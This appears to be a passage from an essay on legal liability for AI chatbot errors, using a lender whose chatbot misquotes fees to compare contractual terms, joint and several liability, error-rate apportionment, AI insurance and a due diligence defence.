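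SCL reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contractual warranties, indemnities and limits on liability to remain the main way of allocating AI risk between businesses. The Taskforce thinks existing English law is mostly adequate, though part of its job is to promote the use of English law (Fountain Court, 2026). A large bank may be able to negotiate an indemnity, but a small lender is more likely to have to accept the developer's standard terms, which may cap the developer's liability at a few months' fees. The AI LEAD Act would make unreasonable limits on a developer's liability unenforceable.

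The European Parliament and Council of the European Union chose *joint and several liability*, which lets the victim recover the full amount from any liable company and leaves the companies to settle their shares among themselves. This protects the victim if one of the companies is insolvent or abroad. The maker of a component, such as a language model, can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions it received. A small software company can also have its business customer agree not to seek reimbursement from it.

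The AI LEAD Act also uses the phrase "jointly and severally liable", but applies it to "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This is confusing because joint and several liability is meant to spare the victim from having to work out each defendant's portion.

A court could estimate each company's share of liability for the lender's chatbot by comparing the model's answers before and after tuning. If the original model misstated the fee in 0.1% of conversations and the tuned version did so in 0.5%, the developer's share would be at most a fifth, or $30,000 of the $150,000. Even that may be too much, since the lender could have given the model the correct figure. Ayres and Balkin suggest a similar approach, in which each company's duty depends on whether it trained the model, tuned it or offered it to the public.

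Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that anyone can trace causes this way when a system adapts its behavior as it works with a user. They would instead hold the enterprise strictly liable, or set up no-fault compensation schemes for particular industries. Their argument fits an agent that has worked for hours with several companies' tools better than it fits a chatbot answering one question about a fee. In the chatbot's case, a court could learn most of what it needs to know from a few thousand test conversations.

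### Will insurers cover it?

The total for 500 refunds of $300 is fairly predictable, so the lender can treat it as a running cost and does not need to insure against it. Insurance is more useful against a rare disaster, such as an update that makes the chatbot misquote every fee for a month.

Losses caused by an AI model are difficult to insure when many companies use the same one. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 lenders, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in an average year and rarely more than $20 million. If all the lenders rely on one model that fails everywhere at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the model fails.

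Some insurers have responded by withdrawing cover. Since January 2026, standard policy wording from Verisk, which many American insurers use, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that insurers, courts and regulators are leaving businesses to pay for chatbots' invented answers. General liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so the lender would need professional liability cover for its borrowers' financial losses.

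Other insurers sell specialized policies. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy might pay if the error rate of the lender's chatbot jumped from 0.5% to 10%, but not if the chatbot had been wrong 2% of the time since launch. To buy one, the lender would also have to measure the chatbot's error rate, which it has so far avoided doing.

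Borrowers who prove that the lender committed fraud may lose access to its insurance, because liability policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing and California law bars insurers from covering a loss caused by the insured's willful act. If the lender is short of money, borrowers may recover more under strict liability, which does not require them to prove anything about the lender's state of mind.

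### A due diligence defence

A legislature could also make the lender liable unless it proves that it took reasonable care. Directors already have such a defense under section 11 of the Securities Act when a registration statement is false. For companies, this would amount to negligence with the burden of proof reversed.

Reversing the burden of proof matters a good deal with AI, because the company holds most of the evidence. Under a due diligence rule, a lender that never tested its chatbot has no evidence of care to show the court and loses, so companies no longer benefit from staying ignorant of what their chatbots say.

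The criminal law on misleading statements offers a precedent for this. In *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), a Canadian company that advertised vacations at "wholesale prices" was charged with misleading advertising. The prosecutor did not have to prove intent, but the company could avoid conviction by proving due diligence. A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld that arrangement. The Court struck down a rule denying the defense to companies that had not promptly corrected the advertisement, because under that rule a company that had been careful throughout could still be convicted.

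The defense works only if companies can tell in advance what diligence requires. For a chatbot that answers questions about prices, a regulator could list a few steps: test its answers against the current contracts before launch and after every update, keep enough records to find the people it misled, and investigate specific complaints within days. A list like this encourages box-ticking and will go out of date as the technology changes. A court should be able to reject a lender's certificate if the lender passed every required test while its support staff were reading complaints about the same false answer.

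Borrowers bear the main cost of the defense. A lender that buys the $200,000 software and documents its testing would owe nothing, and 500 people would again lose $150,000 between them. A legislature could avoid this by making due diligence a defense to penalties and personal liability but not to refunds. The careful lender would then return $300 to each borrower its chatbot misled, without being called dishonest.
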